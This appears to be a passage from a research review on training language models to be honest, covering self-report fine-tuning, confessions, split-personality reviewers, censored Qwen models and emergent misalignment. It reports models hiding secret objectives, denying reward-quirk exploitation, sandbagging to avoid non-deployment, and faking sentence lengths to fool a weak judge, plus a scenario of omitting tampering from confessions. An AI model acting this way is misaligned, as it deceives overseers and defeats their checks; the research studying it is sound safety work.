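| Both halves (the full method) | 61% | 96% | 61% |
| Honest replies only | 95% | 96% | 78% |
| First answers only | 66% | 73% | 29% |

Training on the same 770 honest replies alone does little damage to accuracy, but most of the transfer disappeared. Detection of secret objectives dropped sharply on two of the four tasks, and the researchers recovered no details on any of the four. With the full method, they recovered between 15% and 90% on the same transcripts.

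The second column of figures suggests why. GPT-4.1 was already truthful about its quiz answers 98% of the time, so examples of honest replies had almost nothing to correct. Fine-tuning changes a model more when the model gives an example a low probability. The usual measure is the loss, −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gives to the example text. As a rough illustration, a reply with a probability of 0.98 has a loss of 0.02, while one at 0.73 has a loss of 0.31, about 16 times as much. Training on the false answers lowered the model's truthfulness about them to 73%, which left more for the honest replies to correct.

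An intermediate version supports this account. The researchers again trained only on the honest replies, but wherever the first answer was false, they added an instruction to answer falsely. This made the false answers ones the model would plausibly have given, and some of the transfer returned.

If this is right, training a model on honest answers makes it more honest only when the examples come from situations where it would otherwise have been dishonest. A thousand examples of a model truthfully confirming that Paris is in France would probably teach it nothing. A developer therefore has to find situations where the model already lies or, as this method does, create them.

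Three other changes to the data help to show what the model learned:

- **Belief against fact.** The researchers collected very hard questions on which GPT-4.1 kept giving the same wrong answer. If they trained it to call that answer false, in line with the facts, transfer mostly disappeared. If they trained it to call the answer true, in line with its apparent belief, much of the transfer returned.
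- **Wrong labels.** Reversing a random 10% of the honest replies weakened transfer. This is a mild form of the shuffled-label control, and it shows that the model learned more than a way of talking about its errors.
- **Other training data.** Mixing in an equal amount of ordinary assistant training did not weaken transfer, and it increased the share of details recovered.

The belief test is the most informative of these because it separates honesty from accuracy. A model that had only learned to correct factual errors should have done better with the factually correct labels.

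Li and colleagues also repeated the full training with an instruction in the system prompt of every training example. The table gives the share of details they later recovered.

| Instruction during training | Airline | Location | Link | Email |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 100% | 28% | 55% |
| Admit factual errors when asked | 27% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Value honesty above all else | 88% | 100% | 63% | 68% |
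| Always defend the first answer | 100% | 100% | 35% | 46% |

With an instruction to admit factual errors, the model could fit the data by following the instruction, so training put less pressure on it to change more generally. By that reasoning, an instruction to defend every answer should have produced the most transfer, because every admission went against it, but it clearly helped on only one task. The broad instruction to value honesty helped on two, perhaps because it linked the quiz answers to a wider trait. The same dialogues can therefore teach something narrower or broader depending on the text around them, and Li and colleagues found no simple rule for predicting which.

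### Supplied errors and the model's own

Training a model to give false answers risks making it less accurate elsewhere. Li and colleagues found no significant loss on three difficult tests of science, mathematics and expert knowledge, provided that they told the model to reason step by step. They took this as a sign that the habit of answering falsely had not spread far. In 2026, Chaurasia, Tan and Li tested a model trained with the original method on short factual questions from SimpleQA that GPT-4.1 had answered correctly. The model got 43% of them wrong, which showed that the habit had spread to new facts in a familiar format.

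One way to limit the damage is to use the method only for auditing. A developer leaves the working model unchanged and gives its transcripts to a trained copy, which answers the questions as if it had done the work. Li and colleagues found that this still detected secret objectives well, with an F1 of 0.90 on the best question. But the copy recovered fewer details about the airline and no longer withstood the cover stories.

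Chaurasia and colleagues looked for a version that a developer could use on the working model itself. They asked GPT-4.1 a large set of exam questions ten times each and kept the ones it got right 40–80% of the time. For each question they built two versions of the dialogue, one where the false first answer was a mistake the model had actually made and one where it was a wrong option the model had never chosen. The two versions used the same wording and training settings and differed only in where the errors came from.

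The two studies use "on-policy" differently. Li and colleagues call an error on-policy once training has taught the model to produce it. Chaurasia and colleagues use the term only for errors that the model made before training, and call supplied errors off-policy. The studies therefore don't contradict each other, even though one reports that on-policy errors are necessary for transfer and the other that they transfer badly.

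Training the model on its own errors solved the accuracy problem. It then got 11% of the SimpleQA questions wrong, compared with 48% for the model trained on supplied errors. The untrained model got 9% wrong, presumably because its answers vary from one attempt to the next.

But honesty carried over far less. In the first of two tests, the one more like the training, the researchers gave the model a right or wrong answer to an exam question as its own and asked whether it was true. The score was how much more often the model called wrong answers false than right ones. Without pressure, every model did well, including the untrained one. When the system prompt told the model to argue for its answer and conceal any mistake, the model trained on supplied errors still scored 48 percentage points, while the one trained on its own errors scored 5, about the same as the untrained model. The gap was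 even wider in the second test, which used the two tutoring tasks. Only the model trained on supplied errors reliably revealed its secret objective in reply to open questions.

Chaurasia and colleagues tested two explanations for this difference. One is that a model believes its own mistakes, so training it to disown them teaches it to contradict its beliefs. This would fit the earlier finding that admissions have to match what the model believes. They measured belief by how often GPT-4.1 gave an answer, and built two more training sets from its own errors, matched for difficulty. The model had given the wrong answers in one set 13% of the time on average, and those in the other 65% of the time. If belief were the obstacle, the 13% set should have produced more transfer. Models trained on the two sets performed almost identically on the tutoring tasks, and both did far worse than the model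 trained on supplied errors.

This counts against the explanation but does not refute it. The experiment was small and used only one kind of test. The model also never gives the supplied errors itself, so the researchers couldn't separate the effect of its not believing an error from the effect of the error coming from an outside source.

Their other explanation was that the model had learned a narrow reflex of rejecting its own answers. A model with that reflex should reject its own wrong answers more readily than wrong answers it would never give. The model trained on its own errors did reject more of its own wrong answers than the other model did (47% against 27%), but both models rejected 89% of the wrong answers they would never give. This is only weak evidence against a narrow reflex, because the untrained model also readily rejects supplied errors when it is under no pressure, so both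 models may have had this ability from the start.

The results from both studies suggest another explanation. When GPT-4.1 gives a supplied wrong answer to a question it can answer, it has reason to think the answer is false and only needs to be willing to admit it. It first has to notice the error if the mistake is its own and it is unsure about the question. Training on its own mistakes may mostly teach the model to doubt its answers. That would explain why the model trained this way disowned more of its own errors without becoming more open about secret objectives, which it had no trouble noticing. Neither study tested this explanation directly.

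### Honesty or a habit of confessing

A model could score well on some of these tests by learning to confess whenever someone questions it. GPT-4.1's false-alarm rate rules out the crudest version of this, in which the model always confesses. Li and colleagues report a rate of 0–1%, but their published counts, which match their second-best question, vary more. The trained model made no false admissions in 400 control interrogations on the travel tasks and 43 in 400 (about 11%) on the tutoring tasks. It admitted to real objectives at least 93% of the time on every task. It also named the right airline, which it could not have done merely from a habit of confessing.

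However, some of the model's replies were plainly habit. In three randomly chosen interrogations about the airline, the researchers asked whether the objective had other details. Each time, the model replied "Yes, my last reply was accurate", a stock phrase from its training data.

A more serious alternative explanation is that the model became less obedient. Its secret objective and the order to conceal it both came from the system prompt, so it could be honest only by disobeying. The full method reduced obedience to system prompts from 72% to 61%, while training on honest replies alone, which barely transferred, raised it to 78%. Li and colleagues think weaker obedience contributed to the admissions but is unlikely to be the main cause. An 11-point drop seems too small to explain why the model went from almost never admitting its objective to almost always admitting it. However, their obedience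 test deliberately left out requests involving lies, so it may not show how much less the model obeyed orders to deceive. They also don't report interrogation results for the most useful comparison, the model trained only on first answers, which obeyed the system prompt just 29% of the time.

The same doubt applies to the comparison between supplied errors and the model's own errors. Chaurasia and colleagues also put the order to conceal mistakes in the system prompt, and they did not measure obedience. If training on supplied errors weakens obedience more than training on the model's own errors does, the model may just be returning to the honesty that GPT-4.1 already shows when nobody tells it to lie. A fair test would put the model under pressure to lie without ordering it to. In the travel tasks, the prompt described secrecy as a way to help test a monitoring system, which gave the model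 little reason of its own to hide anything.

Whatever the cause, the trained model is not honest in general. It often answers simple questions falsely without being told to, and admits this only when asked. Only its truthfulness when asked directly about its earlier conduct carried over from the quiz to the secret objectives.

That kind of truthfulness also depends on the model knowing what it did. GPT-4.1's secret objectives were written plainly in its prompt. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) got open models to lie in 12 less straightforward settings, for example by flattering a user or pretending to be bad at chess. They then fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to answer "did you lie?" AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie used in training, but reached only 0.70–0.75 on other kinds, barely better than prompting without any training.

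In one of Hopkins and colleagues' settings, a star beside an option led the model to choose it, and the model then gave an unrelated reason for its choice. They suggest that the model may have no access to the real cause, in which case training on honest answers would not help the model report it. Their labels were also uncertain, since a stronger model changed about a quarter of them when it checked them. How well the training transferred depended on how similar the settings were on the surface. Training on one kind of feigned inability helped with another, but training on factual lies did not help with role-play.

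Basani, Tan and Li (2026), in *Brittle model organisms obstructs deception elicitation work*, tried self-report fine-tuning on a model with a trained-in objective. They first taught Llama-3.3-70B to follow instructions hidden in coded text and to deny doing so. It followed them 81% of the time and admitted it in under 1% of cases. After self-report fine-tuning, admissions rose to 58.5%, but the model now followed the hidden instructions only 8% of the time, and it also confessed on 27.7% of prompts that contained none. These rates give an F1 of about 0.60, while a model that confessed every time would have scored 0.61. Many of the confessions were stock phrases to the effect that its last answer was not the truth.

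Here the method clearly produced a habit of confessing, and it is less clear that the method was at fault. Basani and colleagues found that 500 examples of ordinary chat training also cut the hidden behaviour to 8%, so after fine-tuning of any kind the model had little hidden behaviour left to admit. Llama may also have been a poor choice of model, because *Did you lie?* (2026) found that Llama-3.3-70B answers questions about its own objectives unreliably even before such fine-tuning.

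All the positive results therefore come from GPT-4.1, an April 2025 model whose internal workings outside researchers cannot inspect. Li and colleagues used one random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of a training run, and Chaurasia and colleagues mostly did the same. A different seed could change the size of the effects, and perhaps of the gap between supplied errors and the model's own. Testing the method on another model would require a hidden objective that survives the fine-tuning and a model that can already describe its own objectives accurately.

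## Generic honesty training and separate confessions

A November 2025 study by Anthropic covers more kinds of dishonesty than the self-report experiments on GPT-4.1. It uses five settings in which models say things they apparently know to be false. Three use models previously trained to lie about something specific, and in the other two the pressure to lie comes from the prompt. The researchers fine-tuned models on honest replies about unrelated matters, then measured how often they told the truth in the five settings.

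Training on self-reports in ordinary conversation raised the average honesty rate from 27% to 52%. A third-party summary, *Evaluating Honesty and Lie Detection in AI Models*, gives 65% for generic honesty fine-tuning, probably for a different version of the method. Even at 65%, about a third of the replies were not honest.

Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, reused the Anthropic dialogues and printed examples of them. A system prompt gives the model a professional role and tells it to mislead people, for instance as a car mechanic who plays down dangerous faults. In some dialogues the user asks whether the model has any deceptive goals, and it describes them. In others the user reports grinding brakes and a soft pedal, the mechanic says there is no rush, and the user asks whether that was honest. The model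 then apologises and explains why the car needs an inspection. Only the honest replies serve as training targets. A model that followed these prompts would often have lied at that point, so there is dishonesty for the training to correct, whereas GPT-4.1's quiz answers were already truthful.

The Anthropic result also helps answer the doubt that self-report fine-tuning had made the model less obedient rather than more honest. Ignoring a system prompt won't remove a lie that earlier training put into the model's weights. The average gain over the five settings was 25 points, or 125 in total. If disobedience explained all of it, the two settings with pressure in the prompt would have had to gain more than 60 points each, which is possible but seems unlikely.

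A more mundane explanation is that further training of any kind erodes a lie that researchers recently trained into a model. Training on ordinary chat data eroded the coded instructions in Basani and colleagues' Llama model. Casademunt and colleagues' tests on censored models better show how much this matters.

### An output reserved for honesty

Developers reward answers for many qualities, and some of those rewards favour answers that hide problems. One way around this is to give the model a second place to write, such as a block of text between special markers, and to reward what it writes there only for being true. There is some reason to hope this could work, because current models sometimes write "let's hack" in their reasoning before cheating on a task, apparently because training has put little pressure on them to conceal things there.

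The Anthropic researchers tried several ways of creating an honesty-only block. They trained a model to write in the block in a style quite unlike an assistant's. They also trained a model to answer questions truthfully in the block but lie in its ordinary answers to the same questions, so that it would learn to behave differently in the two places. None of these versions did better than training the assistant to be honest in ordinary conversation and then asking it to reply in the block, without any training on that format. The models also lied in the block about the same things they lied about elsewhere, although every training example there was honest. They seem to have treated the block as another part of the assistant's response, and so carried over the assistant's habits.

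Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026), in *Split Personality Training*, separated the two more thoroughly and had much better results. They trained an honest reviewer into a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights that a developer can switch on and off. The adapter is off while the model writes its answer, so it can't change the answer. A special marker and an instruction then trigger the reviewer, which writes an assessment ending in "pass" or "fail". The developer removes the review before the conversation continues.

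The main test used a version of Llama-3.3-70B trained to exploit invented quirks in a scoring model and to deny doing so. For example, it might add a country's population in brackets because the imaginary scorer rewarded that. Half of the responses under review exploited such a quirk.

| Reviewer | Flagged responses that exploited a quirk | Passed clean responses |
|---|---|---|
| The quirk-exploiting model, without the adapter | 0% | 100% |
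| Original Llama-3.3-70B | 46.1% | 98.3% |
| The quirk-exploiting model, with the adapter | 96.6% | 95.3% |
| The same, with no adapter training on related topics | 96.3% | 95.6% |

The last row is good evidence of transfer between subjects. For that version, Dietz and colleagues removed the four training topics closest to the test, including sycophancy and gaming a reward, and kept seven others, such as fabricated statistics and jailbreaks. The original Llama model had no information about the invented quirks, so its 46.1% is a rough guide to how much a reader could detect from the text alone. It also had not been trained to review, which explains some unknown part of the gap between its score and the adapter's. But the adapter's reviews often described the quirks themselves, which an outside reader could not have known about.

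Dietz and colleagues trained each version once and reported results from the best of two to four instructions. They also tested keeping the adapter off while the model reread its answer, so the reviewer worked from the exact internal state behind it. If the reviewer's advantage came from that state, overall accuracy should have risen, but it fell from 96% to 85–87%. The reviewer may have relied more on what the model's weights stored about the quirks than on that state.

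It is also unclear how much the separate reviewer contributed. Testing this would require training an adapter on the same reviews, written as ordinary replies to a user's follow-up question. If that worked equally well, the result would be another success for general honesty training, and the reviewer's separate personality would be unnecessary.

### Confessions that cannot cost the model anything

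OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking that, after answering, receives a system message asking for a separate "confession". In it, the model lists what its answer was supposed to do, assesses whether it did each of those things, and notes any uncertainties or judgement calls. During training, a judge model scores the confession only for honesty. This score never affects the reward for the answer, so a model that cheats on a test is rewarded for admitting it and keeps the reward it got by cheating.

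The judge doesn't need to know in advance whether the answer broke a rule, so a developer can ask for confessions throughout ordinary reinforcement learning. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that doing so should stop models from learning to confess only in situations that look like safety tests.

OpenAI tested the model on unfamiliar tasks designed to provoke cheating, scheming, invented facts and failures to follow instructions. On average, the model misbehaved and then failed to confess in 4.4% of all responses. Because that figure includes responses with no misbehavior, it is a poor measure of how often the model confessed after misbehaving. A rate of 4.4% would mean that the model left about one violation in seven unconfessed if it misbehaved in 30% of responses, but nearly half if it misbehaved in 10%. Most failures to confess came from ambiguous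 instructions or mistakes that the model had not noticed. Confessions remained effective when the model answered without written reasoning.

In another experiment, the researchers deliberately used a weak judge to grade both the answers and the confessions. The tasks required exact sentence lengths, such as a chef's letter with sentences alternating between 12 and 18 words. The judge was bad at counting, and the model learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences that were not that long. As training went on, the judge missed more and more of these failures, but the model reported them increasingly often in its confessions, eventually nearly every time.

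Barak and colleagues' explanation is that confessing was the easiest way to earn the reward. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a task properly and a 50% chance of fooling the judge with a fake solution. It earns more by faking. When it writes the confession, it can deny the fake, which may again fool the judge half the time, or it can admit the fake and show how the trick worked. A judge that would never have found the trick can often check it once the model points it out. If h is the chance that the judge accepts a true admission and d the chance that it accepts a false denial, confessing pays whenever

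h > d

With d at 50%, the judge only has to accept true admissions more than half the time.

Critics replied that the inequality can reverse when misconduct is subtle. Suppose the judge has a 0.1% chance of noticing some tampering by itself, but a 5% chance of misunderstanding the model's explanation and marking it as inaccurate. Then d is 99.9% and h is 95%, so the model does better by admitting a few trivial faults and leaving out the tampering. OpenAI's researchers responded that they were exploring giving the judge more computing time and penalizing omissions heavily. With these numbers, the penalty would have to be about 50 times the normal reward, because the judge would so rarely catch an omission. The weak-judge experiment didn't have this problem, because anyone can count the words in a sentence once told where to look.

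Using a lie detector as the judge carries a similar risk. *Avoiding AI Deception* reports that training against a detector can produce either honesty or evasion. Hopkins and colleagues found that fine-tuned detectors transfer poorly to new kinds of lie.

### More honest, or only more thorough

A member of the Anthropic team doubted that confession training had made the model more honest. GPT-5 Thinking already confessed quite well without it, and OpenAI's researchers found no deliberate omissions among the missed confessions, before or after training. The tests encouraged bad behaviour in the answer but gave the model no particular reason to lie about it afterwards. If honesty training works by correcting lies, it had little to correct here. On this view, the trained model wrote more complete reports, or became more likely to say that something had gone wrong.

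OpenAI's researchers agreed that blatant lying in confessions was rare, but they did not think the model had just learned to write what its judge rewarded, because the judge scored each report's general accuracy in training, while the test used a different prompt that asked whether the report admitted one specific kind of misconduct, such as deliberately answering problems incorrectly. Their best argument was the weak-judge experiment, in which the model found the trick while pursuing an ordinary reward, without being told to deceive. Ordinary training contains many such incentives to deceive, so a method that keeps confessions truthful despite them would be valuable. The researchers added that a model that tries harder to work out what it did, and then reports it, is more honest for most practical purposes.

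That last point is reasonable if the aim is to monitor a model, because a developer who wants to find instructions the model broke can use a more thorough report whatever produced it. But thoroughness and honesty should transfer differently. Being thorough helps a model report what it had overlooked, though it must also be honest to report what it would gain by hiding.

The weak-judge experiment can't show how much the confession reward improved accuracy, because it didn't include a run with the same judge and no confession training. OpenAI's researchers expected that confessions in such a run would have stayed about as accurate as they were at the start. Their critic thought confessions might have become more accurate anyway, since a model that has learned a trick may also be better at recognising it. If so, the confession reward would explain little of the rise to nearly 100%.

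Barak and colleagues later compared confessions before and after a newer training run, and their results support the critic more than OpenAI. When the model had misbehaved, the largest change was from saying it was unsure whether the misconduct had occurred to naming it as a failure. Expressing uncertainty is not usually a lie, so this looks like an improvement in thoroughness. When the model had behaved well, training changed little, so the model had not simply learned to confess to everything. However, OpenAI's researchers had earlier seen slightly more false admissions on some tests.

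Confessions apparently got worse on one test, in which the model read that OpenAI would not deploy it if it scored above 50%. After training, the model often admitted to submitting wrong answers but did not explain that it was trying to stay below the limit. Barak and colleagues regard most of these confessions as borderline cases. They are more troubling than that, because they omit the motive, which a deceptive model would have the strongest reason to hide.

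The fairest test would give the model a reason to lie in the confession itself. A small independent reproduction with a model of about 8 billion parameters did this with system prompts that pressured the model to be dishonest. Its confessions stayed honest except under an explicit jailbreak. They also depended heavily on the model's ability to check its own work, which willingness to confess can't replace.

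Barak and colleagues also note a limit of fixed report formats: a model might answer every question honestly and still leave out something nobody thought to ask about. In their tests, a second model trying to detect the influence of a hint or a bias often did worse with the confession than with the original reasoning text.

### Dishonesty that the researchers did not plant

Casademunt and colleagues avoided the problem of artificial liars by studying Chinese models that censor political subjects. They tested Qwen3-32B and the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking on 90 questions covering 12 subjects, including the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests and the treatment of Uyghurs. The models often refused to answer or stated falsehoods, but they sometimes answered the same questions correctly, so they had at least some of the knowledge. The researchers picked the questions Qwen3-32B did worst on out of 960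 candidates, so the test exaggerates how often that model misleads people.

To score the answers, the researchers collected more than 1,500 facts from GPT-4.1 mini's responses and had another model verify them. They asked each question ten times and counted a fact as uncovered if the model stated it correctly more often than it contradicted it. After fine-tuning on general honesty data, the smaller Qwen model uncovered 73% of the facts, up from 26%. The larger model also improved, but by less. The honesty data didn't cover the censored subjects, so the models must have learned the extra facts before this fine-tuning.

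The best training data for both models was Dietz and colleagues' reviews, rewritten as ordinary conversations. In these, the assistant gives an answer that may or may not be misleading, the user asks whether it was "fully honest and unbiased", and the assistant replies truthfully. This partly answers the question about separate personalities, because the same material worked well without a separate personality, although on a different test.

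The effect also spread further in the Qwen models than in GPT-4.1, which became truthful only when asked about its conduct. After training to admit faults in an earlier answer, the Qwen models gave more truthful first answers to new questions.

Fine-tuning on Alpaca, a standard set of instructions and answers not specifically about honesty, also made the models more truthful about censored subjects. The benefit disappeared when the models were trained in the same way on the same questions but with answers rewritten by DeepSeek-V3.2, itself a Chinese model, so fine-tuning alone does not seem to weaken censorship. Casademunt and colleagues suggest that the original answers may carry non-Chinese values.

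Answers from a Western model can't be the whole explanation either, because honesty data with the Qwen models' own replies generally worked better than the version with Claude's replies. Honesty data also worked better than the original Alpaca answers. Some of the improvement therefore seems to come from the honest content, but the rise from 26% to 73% overstates that effect. The comparison between datasets used only ten questions, too few to estimate how much each factor contributed.

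The prompting results are a similar reason for caution. Putting 16 truthful question-and-answer pairs before a censored question made the models much more honest, but putting random chat there instead had much of the same effect. The models may simply be worse at censoring themselves in the middle of a long conversation.

These models could also help settle the dispute about confessions. When the researchers asked the smaller Qwen model whether its last response had been inaccurate or biased, it confessed more often after truthful responses than after false ones. When they presented the same responses as another model's work, it judged them almost as well as GPT-4.1 mini did. The model could therefore evaluate the answers, but its confessions were not a useful guide to which ones were false. If confession training made them reliable, greater thoroughness would be a much less convincing explanation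 for the improvement.

### Whether the test models knew they were lying

In most experiments on models trained to lie, researchers assume that the model believes the opposite of what it says. But a model fine-tuned to say that the sky is green may not be lying. It may still represent the sky as blue, which would make the statement a lie, but it may instead have come to believe that the sky is green, or have learned to produce the sentence as a reflex, with no sense of saying anything false.

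In *Did you lie?*, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute examined seven families of openly available models trained to misbehave. They found only limited evidence that most of these models hold the beliefs they supposedly lie about. The models' creators had generally checked that the bad behaviour appeared, which was enough for their purpose of testing auditing methods. The researchers therefore built 13 reasoning models and used the models' written reasoning to verify their hidden beliefs.

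This makes the Anthropic result harder to interpret, because three of its five settings used models trained to lie. If those models had come to believe the falsehoods, honesty training made them more accurate without making them more honest. However, *Evaluating Honesty and Lie Detection in AI Models* reports that the models could recognise their own lies when asked separately, with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.88, which would be surprising if they believed them. But a model with a reflex to answer falsely could also pass this test, since it might give a false answer to one form of question and recognise that answer as false when asked another way. The rise from 27% to 52% is therefore stronger evidence that general honesty data reduces false statements on unrelated subjects than that it reduces a willingness to deceive.

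A reflex would also explain much of Dietz and colleagues' success. Their test model had extensive training to deny exploiting quirks when questioned. If the denial was tied to the usual form of questioning, a new marker and a new set of weights might be enough to bypass it. A model that hid something to serve a goal of its own could then be much harder to expose.

This objection applies less to the Qwen models, because they sometimes told the truth unprompted and could recognise false answers as false. The main test of self-report fine-tuning also didn't depend on such beliefs, because GPT-4.1's secret objectives were in its prompt.

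Failures also become harder to interpret, as *Did you lie?* points out for lie detection. If some of Anthropic's models had no belief that contradicted their false statements, even a perfect honesty-only block could not have revealed one. Repeating the comparison with ordinary honesty training, this time on the Institute's 13 models, would show whether the approach failed or Anthropic's models were a poor test of it.

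## Whether training on falsehoods makes a model generally dishonest

Researchers sometimes train a model to lie about one subject to test methods of detecting lies. Such training can also test whether honesty is a general disposition. If it is, teaching a model to give false or harmful answers in one narrow area should make it less honest elsewhere. Some experiments have found this effect and others have not.

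### Insecure code and broad misbehaviour

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests paired with answers that contained undisclosed security flaws. The model then misbehaved in conversations unrelated to code, which they called emergent misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts that it praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice and lied about facts. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that 20% of its answers were misaligned on eight questions chosen afterwards for their interesting results, but only 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. The lower figure is the better guide to how common the behaviour was.

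Betley and colleagues also trained one comparison model to answer the same requests with secure code. They trained another on the same insecure answers, but changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Neither model became broadly misaligned, so insecure code alone could not explain the effect. The researchers suggested that the model's behaviour makes sense without any bad intention when the request is legitimate. This is the wrongdoing explanation, according to which the effects of narrow training spread only when the model represents the behaviour it is learning as wrong.

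Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and added tests of honesty. Higher scores are better throughout.

| Test | Original GPT-4o | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 51.4% | 50.0% | 26.9% |
| TruthfulQA | 75.5% | 83.0% | 63.5% |
| Completing sentences about power, harm and similar subjects | 91.8% | 90.4% | 77.0% |
| Refusing harmful requests | 99.0% | 99.0% | 98.1% |

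The model worsened most on deception and truthfulness, while its refusals barely changed, so it had not simply lost its safety training. On TruthfulQA, it scored 12 points below the original model. It was further behind the model trained on secure code, but more than a third of that gap came from the secure-code model improving on the original.

The effect was much less reliable in open models. Only 2 of 12 models, each with more than 200 billion parameters, became broadly misaligned in both training runs. Lower TruthfulQA scores were more common. Of the 15 training runs with either problem, only 5 had both, so a model can become less truthful without becoming broadly misaligned. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception. Models with nearly the same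 overall rate of bad behaviour often differed in which kinds had increased.

The comparison with legitimate requests, which is the main support for the wrongdoing explanation, has also become less clear. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on the legitimate version and found almost no misalignment on the usual questions. But when they worded the questions like the training requests, with a note that the answer was "for legitimate purposes only", 7.1% of answers were misaligned. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero, and GPT-4o showed almost no effect, at 0.3%.

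Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, found a similar complication in Qwen2.5-14B. The first step of training on unexplained insecure code pushed the model slightly harder towards misaligned answers than the first step on the same code with a legitimate purpose. After full training, the order reversed, with misalignment rates of 1.8–5.2% for the unexplained code and 4.5–8.0% for the legitimate version.

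### Small amounts of bad data

Most of these studies count shocking answers, which are only loosely related to honesty. *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on either correct or faulty answers in mathematics, medicine and coding, then tested it on three parts of MASK, the test of lying under pressure. On prompts that supplied the relevant facts, training on faulty answers lowered the honesty score from 56.9 to 34.3 for mathematics and from 55.1 to 38.0 for medicine. On prompts asking for disinformation, training on insecure code lowered the score from 71.2 to 36.8, but training on faulty mathematics raised it.

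Hu and colleagues then mixed faulty medical answers into an ordinary set of instructions and answers. With 1% faulty data, or roughly 100 examples in 10,000, Qwen2.5-7B's honesty score was 25% lower than the original model's and over 30% lower than after training on the ordinary data alone. Llama's score fell by only 8% from the original. With 2% faulty data, Llama's score was 10% below the original but about 40% below the score after training on the ordinary data alone. The ordinary data must therefore have made Llama considerably more honest on this test, much as Alpaca data made the censored Qwen models more truthful. Much of the 40% gap comes from the loss of that improvement.

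The results are less convincing on a second benchmark, DeceptionBench, which checks whether a model's final answer contradicts its own reasoning. Qwen's deception rate was 22.8% after training with 2% faulty data, compared with 18.9% after ordinary training. The published percentages imply a test of about 180 scenarios, so the difference is seven scenarios. Llama's rate was lower with 5% faulty data than with none, and lower with 50% than with 30%.

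In a further experiment, Hu and colleagues trained Llama on its own conversations with simulated therapy clients, keeping only those the clients rated highest. The deception rate was 36.5% when all the clients had biased views about their own problems and 27.9% when none did. Rewarding a model for pleasing people can apparently make it less honest even when nobody supplies false answers. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* also reports that faulty data raises deception on unrelated subjects, and that the effect shrinks as the share of faulty data falls, but it comes from the same laboratory, so it is not independent confirmation.

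### A model's own plausible mistakes

In July 2026, two researchers reported an experiment in which training a model on falsehoods barely led it to produce falsehoods elsewhere. They wanted to train on mistakes that a model makes naturally and that ordinary training might reinforce by accident. They gave 400 blog posts to Qwen 2.5 32B and asked it to reason carefully about each author's gender, then commit to an answer. It was wrong 29% of the time, sometimes after citing evidence for the right answer.

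The researchers made two pairs of training sets from these responses. For the first pair, they separated the right responses from the wrong ones. For the second, they took the 284 right responses and made a false copy of each by switching only the final "male" or "female". The reasoning was identical in both versions, so any difference between the models trained on these two sets had to come from the label.

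The models answered questions on unrelated matters, including the 90 about subjects censored in China that Casademunt and colleagues had used. Training on either true or false labels reduced the models' use of the Chinese government's framing by about 14 percentage points. Without the true-label comparison, this drop would have seemed to show that training on falsehoods makes a model more honest. How often the models deflected questions did not depend on the labels either. Gemma 3 27B showed the same pattern, and the conclusion also held with reinforcement learning and preference training.

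One objection is that Qwen may not have known its answers were false. The researchers therefore sampled 16 answers per post and kept the wrong ones that a judge, told to ignore correctness, found persuasive. For the 34 answers that remained, a probe on the model's activations from before it began reasoning still identified the right gender 74% of the time.

Training on these answers had a slightly larger effect. Of the four versions compared, the resulting model was the most dishonest on the censorship questions and the only one to use more government framing than before. But its honesty on MASK did not change.

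Even this version is a weak test of knowing falsehood. A score of 74% on 34 answers means about 25 were correct, and guessing would get about 17. The researchers also trained the probe on authors' true genders, so it may rely on clues that the model itself ignores. The experiment shows that a model can make plausible mistakes and remain almost as honest elsewhere, but it is much weaker evidence about statements that the model firmly represents as false.

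### How strongly the model disbelieves the answer

In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3.6-27B write wrong answers about school mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports, then rewrite them to be more wrong. They sorted the results into five levels of wrongness. A mildly wrong answer might put the Eiffel Tower in Madrid, while an extremely wrong one has it floating in the Gulf of Mexico. None of the answers was harmful.

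After training on the mildest mathematical errors, 4% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with over 60% after training on the worst errors. In all four subjects, misalignment rose with how strongly the original model had disbelieved the training answers. Training on correct answers had no such effect. In multiple-choice questions, the models trained on false answers still gave the true answer a higher probability, even though they stated the false one when answering freely.

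Extremely wrong answers are also absurd, so the model might have learned to be absurd instead of dishonest. A second experiment reduces this worry by holding the falsehood constant. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues chose 12 facts that the model knew, such as the result of the 2016 Brexit referendum, and wrote two false datasets for each. For one, they instructed a model to answer incorrectly, as if Remain had won, and never admit that this was false. For the other, they described a world in which Remain really had won. They removed these instructions before training, so the trained model saw only questions and answers.

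The instruction to answer falsely produced more misalignment for at least 11 of the 12 facts. Among the models trained on that version, misalignment also rose with how much higher a probe still scored the true fact than the false one (correlations of 0.96 on one set of questions and 0.77 on another). So the same false claim can cause more or less misalignment depending on whether the model comes to accept it. But the two datasets differed in wording, and the first may have contained traces of the instruction to deceive.

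These results are compatible with the experiment on authors' genders. A wrong guess about a blogger's gender is much more like a mild arithmetic error, which did little damage in training, than like a claim that the Eiffel Tower is in the sea. Qwen would also have given the same gender answers anyway, so training on them probably changed little, as with GPT-4.1's honest replies about quiz answers. In contrast, Villegas-Suarez and colleagues took answers written under an instruction to be wrong and removed the instruction, which left text that the model would rarely produce by itself. Switching the final word of each gender response also created unlikely text, but only that one word.

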